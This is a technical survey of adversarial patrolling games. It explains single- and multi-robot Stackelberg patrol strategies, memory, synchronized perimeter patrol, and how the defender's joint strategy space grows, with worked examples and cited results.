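# Coordinating several patrolling robots against an intruder: joint strategies and the growth of the defender's choices

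## Patrolling games with one robot, and the count of joint moves for several

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of guarding a place with too few guards. The defender moves one or more patrollers (robots, boats, police units) around a map, while the intruder watches them and attacks somewhere when they are far enough away. Roboticists, game theorists and operations researchers study these games to work out how the patrollers should move. Patrolling games are a type of security game, in which a defender spreads scarce guards over many targets. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) lists police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, air marshals on US domestic flights and Coast Guard patrols among the applications.

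The theory is most developed for a single patroller. This section starts with the one-robot game because the team's game is the same game on a much larger map. A team usually guards best when the defender draws all the robots' moves jointly, so that two robots do not inspect the same door while another is unguarded. Each added robot multiplies the number of joint moves.

### The game

*A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) defines the version of the game that a lot of later work builds on. The map is a directed graph whose vertices are the places where the robot can stand and whose edges are the moves it can make. Some vertices are targets. Each target has a value to each side and a penetration time, the number of time steps that an attack there needs to succeed. At every step the robot crosses one edge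 and inspects the vertex where it arrives. The intruder waits out of sight for as long as it likes, then enters one target and can do nothing else after that. The robot catches the intruder if it visits the target before the penetration time runs out; otherwise the attack succeeds. The intruder may also choose never to attack. The paper's running example has 29 vertices, five of them targets, with penetration times of eight or nine steps.

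The intruder in this game knows the defender's strategy, including its probabilities, and the robot's current location, but not the outcomes of future random draws. Few real intruders know this much, but the assumption is useful because a detection probability that holds against this intruder also holds against any weaker one, as Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo (2020) point out in *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games*. By contrast, other work, such as *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026), assumes that the attacker may know the patrol policy but never the patroller's current location, so it cannot use that location to time an attack.

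### Why a fixed route fails

If the robot can follow a fixed cycle that returns to every target within that target's penetration time, no attack can succeed and the defender does not need to randomize. Basilico and colleagues therefore look for such a cycle first.

When no such cycle exists, every fixed route leaves some target with a gap between visits longer than its penetration time. An intruder who knows the timetable waits until the robot leaves that target at the start of such a gap, then enters and wins with certainty. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) gives this weakness as the reason so many methods use random patrols.

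Randomizing the patrol also has limits. Duan and colleagues consider a map of n vertices, all of them targets with the same penetration time τ. If τ is shorter than the distance between the two most distant vertices, the intruder can attack one of them while the robot is at the other, and no strategy helps. If τ is at least the length of a closed tour of the whole map, a robot that repeats the tour catches every intruder. Between these extremes, the detection probability is at most τ/n. This is because, over a long patrol, some vertex is visited at most once every n steps on average, so a stretch of τ steps contains at most τ/n visits to it on average. An intruder who chooses when to attack that vertex can do at least as well as this average.

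The defender's payoff also depends on whether it randomises over whole routes or single moves. One earlier method drew a whole route at random, had the robot complete it, and then drew another. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2009), in *Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies*, tested this method on three places, each one step from the others, with a penetration time of two. The defender's payoff is 1 if it catches the intruder and 0.1 if it does not. Random two-place routes appear to give an expected payoff of 0.7, but this drops to 0.4 if the intruder waits for the robot to inspect the first place on its route and then enters that place, knowing that the next stop lies elsewhere. Drawing each move separately gives 0.6, and the intruder gains nothing by watching.

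Minimising travel time is no substitute for planning against the intruder, either. John, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *RoSSO*, a software package for computing random patrols, compared three strategies on twelve intersections in San Francisco, with driving times between them and a penetration time of nine minutes. The strategy with the shortest average travel time between intersections had a worst-case detection probability of about one in 85 million, because it was close to a fixed cycle. The strategy with the least predictable return times reached 2 per cent, and the one they optimised directly against a watching intruder reached 9.8 per cent.

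### Commitment and the worst case

The defender commits to a strategy, and the intruder sees it and responds as well as possible. The natural solution is therefore the leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, in which the defender chooses the best strategy to commit to. Basilico and colleagues show that, for strategies with a fixed memory length, committing never leaves the defender worse off than an equilibrium without commitment.

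Suppose that whatever the intruder gains, the defender loses. The intruder's best response to a strategy is then also the response that hurts the defender most. The defender's best strategy against an intruder who responds this way is therefore the maxmin strategy, the one that guarantees the defender the most whatever the intruder does.

The equivalence greatly reduces the computation, because solving one program is enough. Without it, each possible attack (enter target t when the robot is at vertex i) needs its own program, which finds the defender's best strategy among those for which that attack is the intruder's best response. The best of these strategies is then the solution.

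Basilico and colleagues apply the shortcut whenever both sides rank the targets in the same order, but that condition is too weak when the patrol is randomized. Suppose there are two houses, an attack lasts one step, and the robot can reach either house at every step. House A is worth 1 to both sides. House B is worth 2 to the defender and 100 to the intruder, who loses almost nothing if captured. The maxmin strategy sends the robot to A a third of the time and holds the defender's expected loss to 2/3. The defender can do much better by visiting A only about one time in a hundred. The intruder still slightly prefers B, where the robot is nearly always waiting, so the expected loss falls to about 0.02. A shared ranking therefore does not guarantee that the two solutions agree, though they are sure to agree when the intruder's payoffs mirror the defender's up to a change of scale.

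### The one-robot program

The unknowns are the probabilities $\alpha_{i,j}$ that a robot at vertex i next moves to vertex j. Each $\alpha_{i,j}$ is zero where no edge runs from i to j, and the probabilities out of each vertex add up to one. This strategy is Markov because the next move depends only on the current position.

The intruder cares about the chance that the robot fails to arrive in time. For a target t, let $\gamma^{w,t}_{i,j}$ be the chance that a robot starting at i is at j after w steps without having visited t on the way. These chances build up one step at a time:

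$$\gamma^{1,t}_{i,j}=\alpha_{i,j}, \qquad \gamma^{w,t}_{i,j}=\sum_{x\neq t}\gamma^{w-1,t}_{i,x}\,\alpha_{x,j} \qquad (j\neq t)$$

To be at j after w steps, the robot must have been at some x other than t one step earlier, and then moved from x to j. Adding up over all end points j at the moment when the penetration time d(t) runs out gives the chance of a miss:

$$q_{i,t}=\sum_{j\neq t}\gamma^{d(t),t}_{i,j}$$

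If a successful attack on t is worth v(t) to the intruder and capture costs it ε, the strictly opposed game becomes:

$$\text{minimise } u \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(t)\,q_{i,t}-\varepsilon\,(1-q_{i,t})\le u \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } t$$

There is one such constraint for each combination of the robot's position when the intruder attacks and the target the intruder chooses. The value u is the most the intruder can earn from any attack. If u is negative, the intruder stays away.

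The recursion is difficult to optimize because it multiplies unknowns by unknowns. With three places and a penetration time of two, a robot at place 1 can catch an intruder who enters place 2 in three ways: it goes there at once, it stays put for a step and then goes, or it goes by way of place 3. The probability of the detour is $\alpha_{1,3}\,\alpha_{3,2}$, a product of two unknowns, as is the probability of the delayed move. With a penetration time of nine, the products contain up to nine probabilities. In an ordinary one-shot game, the unknowns are the probabilities of complete plans, every payoff is a weighted sum of them, and linear programming reliably finds the optimum. The products arise here because a patrolling robot uses the same $\alpha_{i,j}$ each time it returns to i. They make the problem non-convex, so a solver can settle on a strategy that no small change improves while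 a better one exists elsewhere. John and colleagues, in RoSSO, accept this, improve strategies by following gradients (the direction of steepest improvement), and restart many times from random points.

The program also grows quickly. In the form above, it has on the order of (targets × n² × longest penetration time) variables, or about 38,000 for the 29-vertex example. If the robot's move may depend on its last two positions, n² becomes n⁴ and the count exceeds 30 million. Duan and colleagues use a recursion with fewer variables, which records only the start and the target and omits the end point j, but it still contains the products.

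In 2009 Basilico and colleagues needed more than 48 hours to solve the 29-vertex example when they tried every possible intruder response. Removing the vertices that a rational robot would never visit cut the number of programs from 812 to 240 and the time to about 31 hours. Also discarding attacks that another attack always matches or beats left 30 programs, which took 29 minutes. The strictly opposed version took 48 seconds. By 2023 a RoSSO run for one robot on the twelve San Francisco intersections took about three seconds on a laptop, though the resulting strategy was not guaranteed to be the best.

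### What memory adds

A Markov strategy chooses each move using only the robot's current position, which can weaken the defence. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) gives an example with a middle point X between two targets, A and B, which each have a penetration time of four. If a robot at X does not remember which target it came from, it can do no better than choose between A and B with equal probability. An intruder who enters A just as the robot sets off for B then succeeds half the time. With one bit of memory, the robot can alternate between the targets, reaching each every four steps and stopping every attack.

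Memory can help even where every place is one step from every other. Basilico and colleagues had argued in 2009 that on such maps the robot needs no memory, not even of its current position. Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, refuted this with the same three places and penetration time of two. A robot that chooses each place with probability 1/3 at every step catches the intruder with probability 5/9, about 0.556. It does better if it remembers whether the step is odd or even. On even steps it goes to the first place with probability p and otherwise to the third, and on odd steps it goes to the second place with probability p and otherwise to the third. Any two consecutive steps include one of each kind, so the robot catches an attack on the first or second place with probability p, and an attack on the third with probability 1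 − p². Setting the two equal gives p ≈ 0.618, the golden ratio minus one, and Brázdil and colleagues prove that no strategy does better.

Their second example has five places, two with penetration time 2 and three with penetration time 3. No strategy based on a fixed number of past positions is optimal here, however large the number. One optimal strategy tosses a fair coin at each step. On heads, the robot goes to the next of the first two places in strict alternation, and on tails, it goes to the next of the other three in strict rotation. This strategy detects every attack with probability 1/2. After a long run of heads, the robot can no longer tell from its recent positions which of the three places is next, but it can always tell from a counter that runs from one to six.

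This is why researchers study finite-memory strategies. The robot stores a whole number, and the strategy gives the probability of moving from one pair (vertex, number) to another. This is a Markov strategy on a larger map whose vertices are the pairs, so the program of the previous section still applies. Combining memory with randomness can work better than using either alone. Klaška and colleagues study attacks whose damage grows until the robot arrives. In their example with two targets, one worth twice the other, no fixed route keeps the expected damage below 8. The best memoryless random patrol reduces it to about 7.7, and a patrol that combines memory with one well-placed coin toss reduces it to 6.

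Brázdil and colleagues proved that every such game has an optimal strategy. They also gave an algorithm that, for any tolerance, constructs a finite-memory strategy within that tolerance of the optimum, in time exponential in the size of the game. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every tolerance unless P = NP. This is because, with n places and a penetration time of n everywhere, a perfect defence exists exactly when the map has a closed tour that visits every place once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

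In practice, it was unclear how much memory to give each vertex. Too little rules out good strategies, and too much makes the search unmanageably large. The right amount depends on more than the shape of the map. Kůr and colleagues describe a star with three targets around a centre, where the centre needs three memory values if all penetration times are 6. If the times are 4, 8 and 8, the centre needs four and the first target needs two. Their method starts with one memory value at every vertex and optimises the strategy. It then takes the attacks whose damage is within a quarter of the worst and works out, for each state, how the move probabilities would have to change to reduce the damage from each attack. Where two attacks require opposite changes, as the attacks on A and B do at X, the method adds a memory value and optimises again.

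The tests covered more than 50 maps, with 200 runs each, three minutes per run and at most 300 states. The automatic method matched or beat uniform memory on almost every map. On a two-floor office building, four memory values per vertex are enough in principle for a perfect patrol. The automatic method found one within the time limit, but no run with uniform memory did. On an airport with 19 halls, the automatic method did worse than a simple rule that gives each vertex as many memory values as it has exits.

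Similar gains appear when the measure is speed. In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) give each inner point of a corridor two copies, so that the robot remembers which way it is heading. By their formulas, the average time to reach an intruder in a corridor of 20 points falls from 121.5 steps to 13.2. The lower figure comes from an extreme case in which the robot sweeps from end to end, which makes it fully predictable to anyone who knows the rule. They say that randomised patrolling by several agents has been studied less, and suggest dividing a large map among the agents.

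### Joint, independent and separate strategies

A defender with several robots can plan for them in three ways. Under a *joint strategy*, it draws the robots' moves together, so one robot's move can depend on another's. Under *independent strategies*, it plans the robots' move probabilities together, but each robot draws its own moves. Under *separate strategies*, it computes each robot's probabilities without considering the others.

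In an example with two robots and three doors, each door is one step from the others and an attack takes one step. If each robot solves its own one-robot game, it picks every door with probability 1/3. Both miss a given door with probability 4/9, so the detection probability is 5/9, or 0.556. The robots can do better while still choosing independently if the first goes to door A and the second to door B, each with probability 0.618, and each otherwise goes to door C. Every door then has a guard with probability 0.618. The algebra is the same as for the golden-ratio patrol above, with two robots in one step instead of one robot in two steps, and the same proof shows that 0.618 is the limit for independent choices. A joint strategy that picks one of the three pairs of doors at random reaches 2/3, the maximum possible because two robots can cover at most two of the three doors.

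*Stochastic Multi-Robot Monitoring on Graphs under Markovian Mobility* (Ben-Ameur, Chahed and Nematollahi, 2026) bounds how much robots can lose by moving independently instead of coordinating. Its objective is the long-run chance that some robot is watching a given place, which is simpler than the patrolling game's. If all R robots independently follow the same well-chosen strategy, they achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/R)^R of what full coordination could. That is 75 per cent for two robots, 70 per cent for three, and never below 63 per cent. Coordinating four robots in two pairs raises their guarantee from 68 to 75 per cent. These guarantees do not carry over to the patrolling game, because the objective includes no penetration time and no intruder who sees both robots at one end of the map and strikes at the other.

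### Counting configurations and joint moves

A configuration is the list of all the robots' positions at one moment. Basilico and colleagues handle a general team by treating the configuration as the position of a single fictitious robot, and the list of the robots' moves as its action. In principle, the one-robot program can then run over configurations instead of single positions.

With n vertices and R robots there are $n^R$ configurations. If each robot has m permitted moves from every vertex, each configuration has $m^R$ joint moves, which makes $(nm)^R$ joint move probabilities. Independent strategies need only $Rnm$. For a modest map of 20 vertices with four moves from each:

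| Robots | Configurations | Configurations if robots are interchangeable | Joint move probabilities | Independent move probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 210 | 6,400 | 160 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,540 | 512,000 | 240 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 8,855 | 40,960,000 | 320 |

When the robots are identical, it makes no difference which robot is where, so configurations that differ only in the robots' labels can be merged. R robots can be labelled in R! ways, so at most R! configurations merge into one, and fewer when two robots share a vertex. For four robots, this reduces the number of configurations by a factor of at most 24, and on this map by a factor of 18. Merging also reduces the number of joint move probabilities by a factor of at most R!, here from 40,960,000 to 1,837,620. Where robots are close enough to trade destinations, some of the remaining joint moves lead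 to the same result, and merging those reduces the number by at most another factor of R!. However, each extra robot multiplies the original number of joint move probabilities by 80.

Independent strategies avoid the growth in unknowns but not the growth in checking. The intruder still sees the whole configuration and picks the worst one for the defender, so the solver has to examine all $n^R$ configurations. In RoSSO, John and colleagues computed independent strategies for the twelve San Francisco intersections, where one, two and three robots have 12, 144 and 1,728 configurations. Runs took 3.07, 10.9 and 174 seconds on average. Splitting the intersections into districts, with one robot confined to each, took under two seconds and gave higher detection probabilities. Robots free to roam could have copied any such split, so their detection probabilities were lower because the search did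 not reach the best strategy. Dividing a large map well is itself a hard problem.

The problem grows with the number of robots in three ways, and a method that limits one may not limit the others. The number of joint positions grows as $n^R$, and memory adds to it. With three memory values at each of 20 vertices, four robots have 12,960,000 configurations instead of 160,000. Even without memory, two robots on 20 vertices exceed the 300 states that Kůr and colleagues allowed for one robot in 2025. The number of joint moves per step grows as $m^R$, which matters most when the defender chooses a move, since four robots with four options each have 256 joint moves. The number of joint routes grows fastest, because route length is also in the exponent. From a given start, one robot with four options has about a million routes of ten steps, and two robots have about a trillion pairs of routes. The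 advantage of using whole routes is that a game of fixed length is then linear in the unknown probabilities. Because listing a trillion pairs is impractical, methods that work with routes usually rely on strategy generation, which solves the game with a few routes, adds a best response, and repeats until no addition improves the result.

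## Robots patrolling a closed fence in step

On a closed fence, a team's joint strategy can be reduced to a single unknown number. *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* (Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, 2008) introduced the method, and *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) developed it in full. Their opening example is a fence 100 metres round, guarded by four robots that move at one metre per second. If the robots spread out evenly and all go the same way, one of them passes each point every 25 seconds. Four robots can't visit every point more often than that, but an intruder who needs only 20 seconds can get through between visits. The robots therefore have to turn round now and then, at times the intruder can't predict.

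### One coin for the whole team

The method divides the fence into N segments, each of which takes a robot one time step to cross and inspect. Segments are shorter on muddy ground and at corners, where robots are slower. The k robots start d = N/k segments apart, all facing the same way. At every step, the team tosses one biased coin. With probability p, every robot moves one segment forward. With probability 1 − p, every robot turns round within its segment, which takes τ steps (usually one). Because the robots all make the same move, the spacing between them stays constant.

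This is a joint strategy in the strict sense, since one robot's move determines all the others, but it has only one probability to set. On a fence of 12 segments, each robot has 24 combinations of position and heading, so three robots have 13,824 configurations. Each configuration has eight joint moves, so a general joint Markov strategy has 110,592 probabilities. The intruder also has fewer distinct choices, because all the stretches between neighbouring robots are equivalent and only the d segments of one stretch need checking. Adding robots shortens that stretch, so a larger team makes the problem easier, whereas on a general map it makes the problem much harder.

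To stay in step, the robots must all use the same random choice of whether to turn. Agmon and colleagues suggest a central controller, radio contact, or a pseudorandom number generator that every robot starts from the same seed. The shared seed needs no communication during the patrol, but anyone who obtained it could predict every turn.

The intruder knows p and sees the robots' positions and headings. If the penetration time is t, randomising helps only if

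$$\frac{d+\tau}{2}\le t<d$$

If the penetration time t is at least d, the number of segments between neighbouring robots, the robots can catch every intruder by circling the fence. If t is below the lower limit, some segment is always out of reach, because the robot behind it is too far away and the robot ahead has to turn round first. With robots 16 segments apart and a one-step turn, penetration times from 9 to 15 fall between these two cases.

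### The argument for equal gaps and simultaneous turns

Agmon and colleagues prove that spacing the robots equally and having them turn at the same time maximises the detection probability at the weakest segment. The proof starts from the fact that a robot must pass through all the nearer segments to reach a distant one, so its chance of arriving within t steps does not rise with distance. Moving two neighbouring robots closer together therefore never lowers the detection probability anywhere between them, and raises it somewhere.

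The gaps around the fence always add up to N, so the largest gap is at least N/k, and only equal spacing keeps it that small. The robots can keep the gaps equal permanently only if they turn together. If two neighbours choose their directions by separate coin tosses, they may move apart, and the gap between them then grows from N/k to N/k + 2. If they move towards each other instead, some other gap must grow. In either case, the intruder goes to the gap that has grown.

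The argument assumes that every robot goes straight with the same given probability p at every step. Under that assumption, it compares different spacings, and robots that turn together with robots that turn separately. It does not consider robots that remember earlier moves or vary p over time, or joint rules in which the robots' moves depend on each other without being identical. Agmon and colleagues say that it is hard to prove or disprove that their memoryless rule is the best, and leave longer memory to future work. The theorem also relies on the symmetry of the ring, and moving in step can reduce protection on a general map.

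The result still holds with poorer sensors. If a robot detects an intruder in its segment only with some fixed probability, a second visit becomes useful, so the calculation has to count later visits as well as the first. The detection probability still falls with distance, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### Finding the best p

To find the chance of detecting an attack on a particular segment, the method treats the robots as fixed and the segment as moving. When the robots go forward, the segment moves one place towards the robot behind it, and after they turn, it moves the other way. This gives a Markov chain with two states for each of the d places, one for each heading, and a final state that the segment enters when it meets a robot. The chain never leaves the final state, because further visits don't change the result once a robot has caught the intruder. The detection probability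 is the chance of reaching the final state within t steps.

The calculation keeps p as a symbol, so its result is a set of d polynomials $f_1(p),\dots,f_d(p)$, one for each segment, of degree at most t. The best p is the maxmin choice:

$$p^*=\arg\max_{0\le p\le 1}\ \min_{1\le i\le d} f_i(p)$$

On a graph of all d curves, the team's guarantee at each p is the height of the lowest curve. This guarantee can be highest only where a single curve peaks or two curves cross. The algorithm, FindP, lists every peak and crossing, discards those that lie above some other curve, and keeps the highest of the rest. Unlike solvers for the general patrolling program, FindP cannot return a strategy that is only locally best, because it solves for one unknown and examines every candidate.

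Building the polynomials takes on the order of d³ operations. Finding the crossings takes about t² operations for each of the d² pairs of curves, so the whole method takes on the order of (N/k)⁴ operations. Doubling the number of robots on the same fence cuts this count by a factor of 16.

The guarantee depends heavily on the distance between robots. With a penetration time of 8, Agmon and colleagues found that the best guarantee falls from 0.423 when the robots are 9 segments apart to 0.05 when they are 15 apart. On a fence of 180 segments, that means 20 robots catch a well-informed intruder about two times in five, and 12 robots catch it one time in twenty. With 23 robots, the gaps are shorter than eight segments, and the team can catch every intruder by circling. When the robots are 16 segments apart, the best p is above 0.8 for every penetration time from 9 to 15. The weakest segment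 is then past the middle of the gap, closer to the robot ahead, which is moving away and has to turn around before it can help.

### A worked example

This example is a new calculation, not one from the papers. Three robots are spaced four segments apart along a fence of 12 segments, and the penetration time is three steps. Turning around takes one step, during which the robot inspects the segment it is standing in. The attack begins as the robots take their next step, so they have three moves to catch the intruder. Segments 1, 2 and 3 lie ahead of a robot, and the next robot stands in segment 4 when the attack begins.

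The coin allows eight sequences of three moves, with each move either straight (S) or a turn (T). By symmetry, a segment counts as inspected whichever robot reaches it.

| Moves | Probability | Segments inspected |
|---|---|---|
| S S S | p³ | 1, 2, 3 |
| S S T | p²(1 − p) | 1, 2 |
| S T S | p²(1 − p) | 1, 4 |
| S T T | p(1 − p)² | 1 |
| T S S | p²(1 − p) | 2, 3, 4 |
| T S T | p(1 − p)² | 3, 4 |
| T T S | p(1 − p)² | 1, 4 |
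| T T T | (1 − p)³ | 4 |

Adding up the rows in which each segment appears gives the four detection probabilities:

$$f_1=p+p(1-p)^2,\qquad f_2=p^2(2-p)$$

$$f_3=p-p^2+p^3,\qquad f_4=(1-p)(1+p^2)$$

The last two add up to 1 for every p, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less. They are equal when p − p² + p³ = 0.5, at p ≈ 0.648. At that value, $f_1$ is about 0.73 and $f_2$ about 0.57, so segments 3 and 4 are the weakest and the team's guarantee is exactly 0.5. Three robots can inspect at most nine segments in three steps, so the counting limit from the one-robot game becomes 9/12, or 0.75, for any strategy.

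The result is sensitive to how the fence is divided into segments. In the Markov chain of Agmon and colleagues, d whole segments lie between neighbouring robots, not counting the segments the robots occupy. With four segments between robots and a penetration time of three, this convention gives a guarantee of 0.25. On a stretch this short, one extra segment halves the guarantee.

### Testing the theorem on the example

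Suppose the three robots keep p = 0.648 but each toss their own coin. A robot can reach segment 3 either by going straight three times from behind, or by turning and coming back from the far side. In a team that moves in step, these two events exclude each other, so their probabilities add to 0.5. With separate coins, both can happen at once, which wastes a visit, and the chance of detection falls to about 0.44.

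That is only the loss at the first attack, and an intruder who waits does much better. Sooner or later one robot turns and takes a step back while the robot ahead of it takes two steps forward. They are then seven segments apart and facing away from each other. Each needs one step to turn and can then cover only two segments of the gap, so the intruder is certain to succeed by entering one of the two segments in the middle. Separate coins therefore guarantee no chance of catching the intruder here, and the case for turning together is, if anything, stronger than the theorem implies.

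Longer memory is a different matter. Let the team still move in step, but let its chance of turning depend in any way on everything it has done so far. At any moment, the detection probabilities of segments 3 and 4 then add up to

$$1+\Pr(\text{turn, then straight})-\Pr(\text{straight, then anything, then turn})$$

At the moment when the team is least likely to turn, it turns with some probability m. The chance that it turns and then goes straight is at most m(1 − m), because it never goes straight with probability above 1 − m. The chance that it goes straight now and turns two steps later is at least (1 − m)m, because it never turns with probability below m. The chances of catching the intruder at the two segments therefore add up to at most 1. (If the probability of turning has no minimum, a moment when it is close enough to its lower limit works as well.) An intruder who waits for that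 moment and attacks the weaker segment succeeds at least half the time. In this example, memory therefore gives the team no advantage over the single coin, provided that the robots stay in step and choose only between going straight and turning.

This settles only one small case. It doesn't cover robots that can wait in place or teams whose robots make different but coordinated moves. For those, the only limit established here is 0.75, which comes from counting inspections.

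### Closed formulas, and what a heading is worth

The Markov chain calculation has to be repeated for every new gap length and penetration time. Buermann and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling strategies via lattice paths*, replaced it with formulas that give the detection probabilities directly. Their method counts the routes by which a robot can reach the attacked segment. Each route is drawn as a path on a grid, where a step towards the target goes right and a step away goes up.

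The simplest case is an omnidirectional robot, such as one on rails, which can move either way at any step without turning. Suppose that the target is a segments away in one direction and that each step goes that way with probability r. A robot that takes i steps away has to make up for them with i extra steps towards the target, so it arrives after a + 2i steps. Some orderings of these steps would reach the target too early, and a classical result called the reflection principle counts how many to remove. The chance of arriving from this side within t steps is

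$$\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor (t-a)/2\rfloor}\left[\binom{a+2i-1}{i}-\binom{a+2i-1}{i-1}\right]r^{\,a+i}(1-r)^{i}$$

If the target is two segments away and the robot makes one detour, the bracket is 3 − 1 = 2, which counts the routes "away, towards, towards, towards" and "towards, away, towards, towards". A segment's detection probability is this sum plus the matching sum for the opposite direction around the fence, with distance d − a and probability 1 − r.

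The formula is longer for a directional robot, which has to turn before it can go back. A turn followed by a step appears on the grid as a corner, but two turns in a row return the robot to its original direction and don't appear in the path. Buermann and Zhang call such a pair a spin. They count the paths by number of corners, then count the ways to insert the spins.

For omnidirectional robots, the formulas also narrow down where the intruder will enter. Among the segments that robots can reach in time from one side only, just the farthest on each side can be the weakest, so the intruder will never choose the others. This leaves 2t − d + 3 curves to compare. With robots d = 100 segments apart and a penetration time of t = 50, that is 3 curves instead of about 100.

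In 2022, with the robots 50 segments apart, Buermann and Zhang's implementation of the Markov chain took about 44 hours on average to produce the curves. With the formulas, only the search for the best p remained. At 100 segments, that search took 24 seconds for the shortest penetration time and under seven and a half minutes for the longest. It took about 15 times as long for directional robots. The comparison probably overstates the formulas' speed advantage, because the slow version multiplied symbolic matrices in a general-purpose algebra package. A program that stored each polynomial as a list of coefficients and updated the lists step by step would need well under a million additions at 50 segments, taking about a second or less. The formulas are more valuable for the analysis they allow, such as the proof that most segments can be ignored.

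The faster program let Buermann and Zhang compare the two kinds of robot over many gap lengths. The directional robot's best guarantee is up to 0.4 higher. With gaps of 28 segments or more, an omnidirectional robot's guarantee is below 0.1 even for the longest penetration time. A directional robot reaches 0.457 with gaps of 20 segments, and with gaps of 80 it guarantees more than 0.18 for half of the penetration times. Slower turning does little harm. With gaps of 30 segments, each extra step of turning time raises the shortest workable penetration time by one, but otherwise changes the guarantee by less than 0.023.

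Buermann and Zhang explain that the directional robot does better, despite being less agile, because it tends to keep going forward. After it turns, what was backward becomes forward, so it makes long runs in both directions. The omnidirectional robot has to favour one direction permanently or wander. For most penetration times, its best strategy is to choose each direction with probability close to one half, which makes its path close to a random walk that covers little ground.

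A heading is one bit of memory. An omnidirectional robot that remembered which way it last moved, and could wait for a step, could copy the directional robot's patrol exactly. The gap of up to 0.4 therefore measures how much a robot with no heading loses under the memoryless rule. This fits the worked example, where the robots had a heading and further memory did not help.

For a related problem, *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) derives a closed formula for when a single attacker beats a team of coordinated defenders, in the special case where the attacker starts at the boundary.

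An open fence, with two ends, is harder. Each robot must go back and forth along its own section, so the longest time between visits is nearly twice what it is on a ring of the same length. The symmetry is also lost, because a robot near an end is in a different situation from one in the middle. Agmon and colleagues therefore compute a separate p for each position of the robot. They take each value from curves calculated as if the robot kept the same p throughout the attack, although its p changes as soon as it moves. The optimality proof for the closed fence does not apply to this procedure.

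### When a robot has to stop and inspect

In the models described so far, a robot that detects an intruder reports it and moves on. In practice, it may have to stay to search the spot with other sensors or hold the intruder. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling: Facing Coordinated Attacks* (Sless, Agmon and Kraus, 2014) studies what happens if the intruder has an accomplice who attacks after the first robot has left the patrol. *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling: Handling sequential attacks* (Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus, 2019) extends the analysis.

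Their example has seven robots on a fence of 84 segments, 12 apart, with a penetration time of 8. When one robot stops, the other six have to spread out until they are 14 apart. The plan that minimises the longest trip sends the two neighbours of the missing robot five segments towards the gap, the next two robots three segments, and the two on the far side one segment. In general, the longest trip is

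$$\frac12\cdot\frac{k-2}{k-1}\cdot d$$

The stopped robot helps at first because it watches the eight segments around it that no other robot can reach in time. After four steps, the other robots can reach all eight.

The robots respread fastest if each goes straight to its new place and waits there. But this plan is fully predictable and leaves whole stretches of fence unvisited, so the accomplice picks one of them and gets through. The robots need random routes that all end in the right places, and they can no longer share one coin because each has a different distance to cover.

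The detection probability the robots can guarantee depends on what they know about the timing of the second attack. Sless Lin and colleagues assume that the intruders fix both places and both times before the first attack, for instance because they have to get into position unseen. If the robots know exactly when the second attack will come, two routes per robot are enough, one forward and one back. By then the gaps that need covering are at most 2t long, so every segment lies on one of the routes, and choosing between them with equal probability gives a detection probability of one half. If the robots know only a window of time, the guarantees are as follows, where d is the spacing between robots and k is the number of robots, both before one stopped.

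| What the robots know about the second attack | Guaranteed detection probability |
|---|---|
| Its exact time | 1/2 |
| A short window soon after the first attack, or a window that opens at least d − t/2 steps after it | 1/2 |
| A somewhat longer early window, or one that opens at least d − t steps after the first attack | 1/3 |
| Any other known window | at least t(k − 1)/(2N), which is never below 1/4 |

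Once the robots have respread, they can guarantee a detection probability above one half, the figure that Sless Lin and colleagues present as the most any strategy can guarantee. In their example, the six remaining robots could circle the fence 14 segments apart, after all waiting the same random number of steps between 0 and 13. In any eight steps they would cover 8 of every 14 segments. An intruder who had fixed its plan in advance could not know which ones, so the detection probability would be 8/14, or about 0.57, everywhere.

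The same six robots guarantee only 0.05 against an intruder who keeps watching them. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the intruder cannot react. That assumption also matters while the robots are respreading, since an accomplice who could see which routes they had taken would choose better. Sless Lin and colleagues also exclude simultaneous attacks. Two intruders who strike at once can choose places that guarantee one of them gets through, but they must accept that the other may be certain to be caught.

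The hardest case is also the most likely one, in which the robots have no information about when the second attack will come. A fixed duration for the respreading fails here, however random the routes are, because every robot is in a known place when the respreading ends. If the accomplice starts an eight-step attack four steps before then, no robot can be more than four segments from its known place during the attack. The middle of each gap is seven segments away, so an attack there goes undetected. Sless and colleagues computed the best routes for a respreading of 15 steps and an attack at its start. With those routes, the detection probability was 0.5 for that attack and zero for one that began 12 steps later.

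The team therefore has to draw the duration at random as well, using one duration for all the robots, and then each robot draws its own route of that length. The solver has to consider all the durations together. Each duration alone has a guarantee of zero, so optimising them separately does not show which ones cover each other's weak moments.

### Pruning the routes

At every step of the respreading, a robot can continue, turn or stay put, so each step can triple the number of routes. Twelve steps allow at most 531,441 sequences of moves, but the robot must end in the right place, which rules out many of them. In one case that Sless Lin and colleagues report, 21,745 routes remained.

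Many of these routes are unnecessary. One route dominates another if it catches the intruder whenever the other does, for every segment and starting time of an attack. Moving probability from the dominated route to the better one never lowers the detection probability anywhere, so the solver can drop the dominated route without losing the optimum. In the case with 21,745 routes, this left 3,355. Sless Lin and colleagues tested the pruning in more than 11,000 settings, with 2 to 10 robots, 3 to 6 segments apart, and up to 12 steps of respreading. It worked best for long penetration times, because many different routes then catch the same attacks. The number of surviving routes still grows exponentially in the worst case, but the solvers could not handle the problem at all without pruning.

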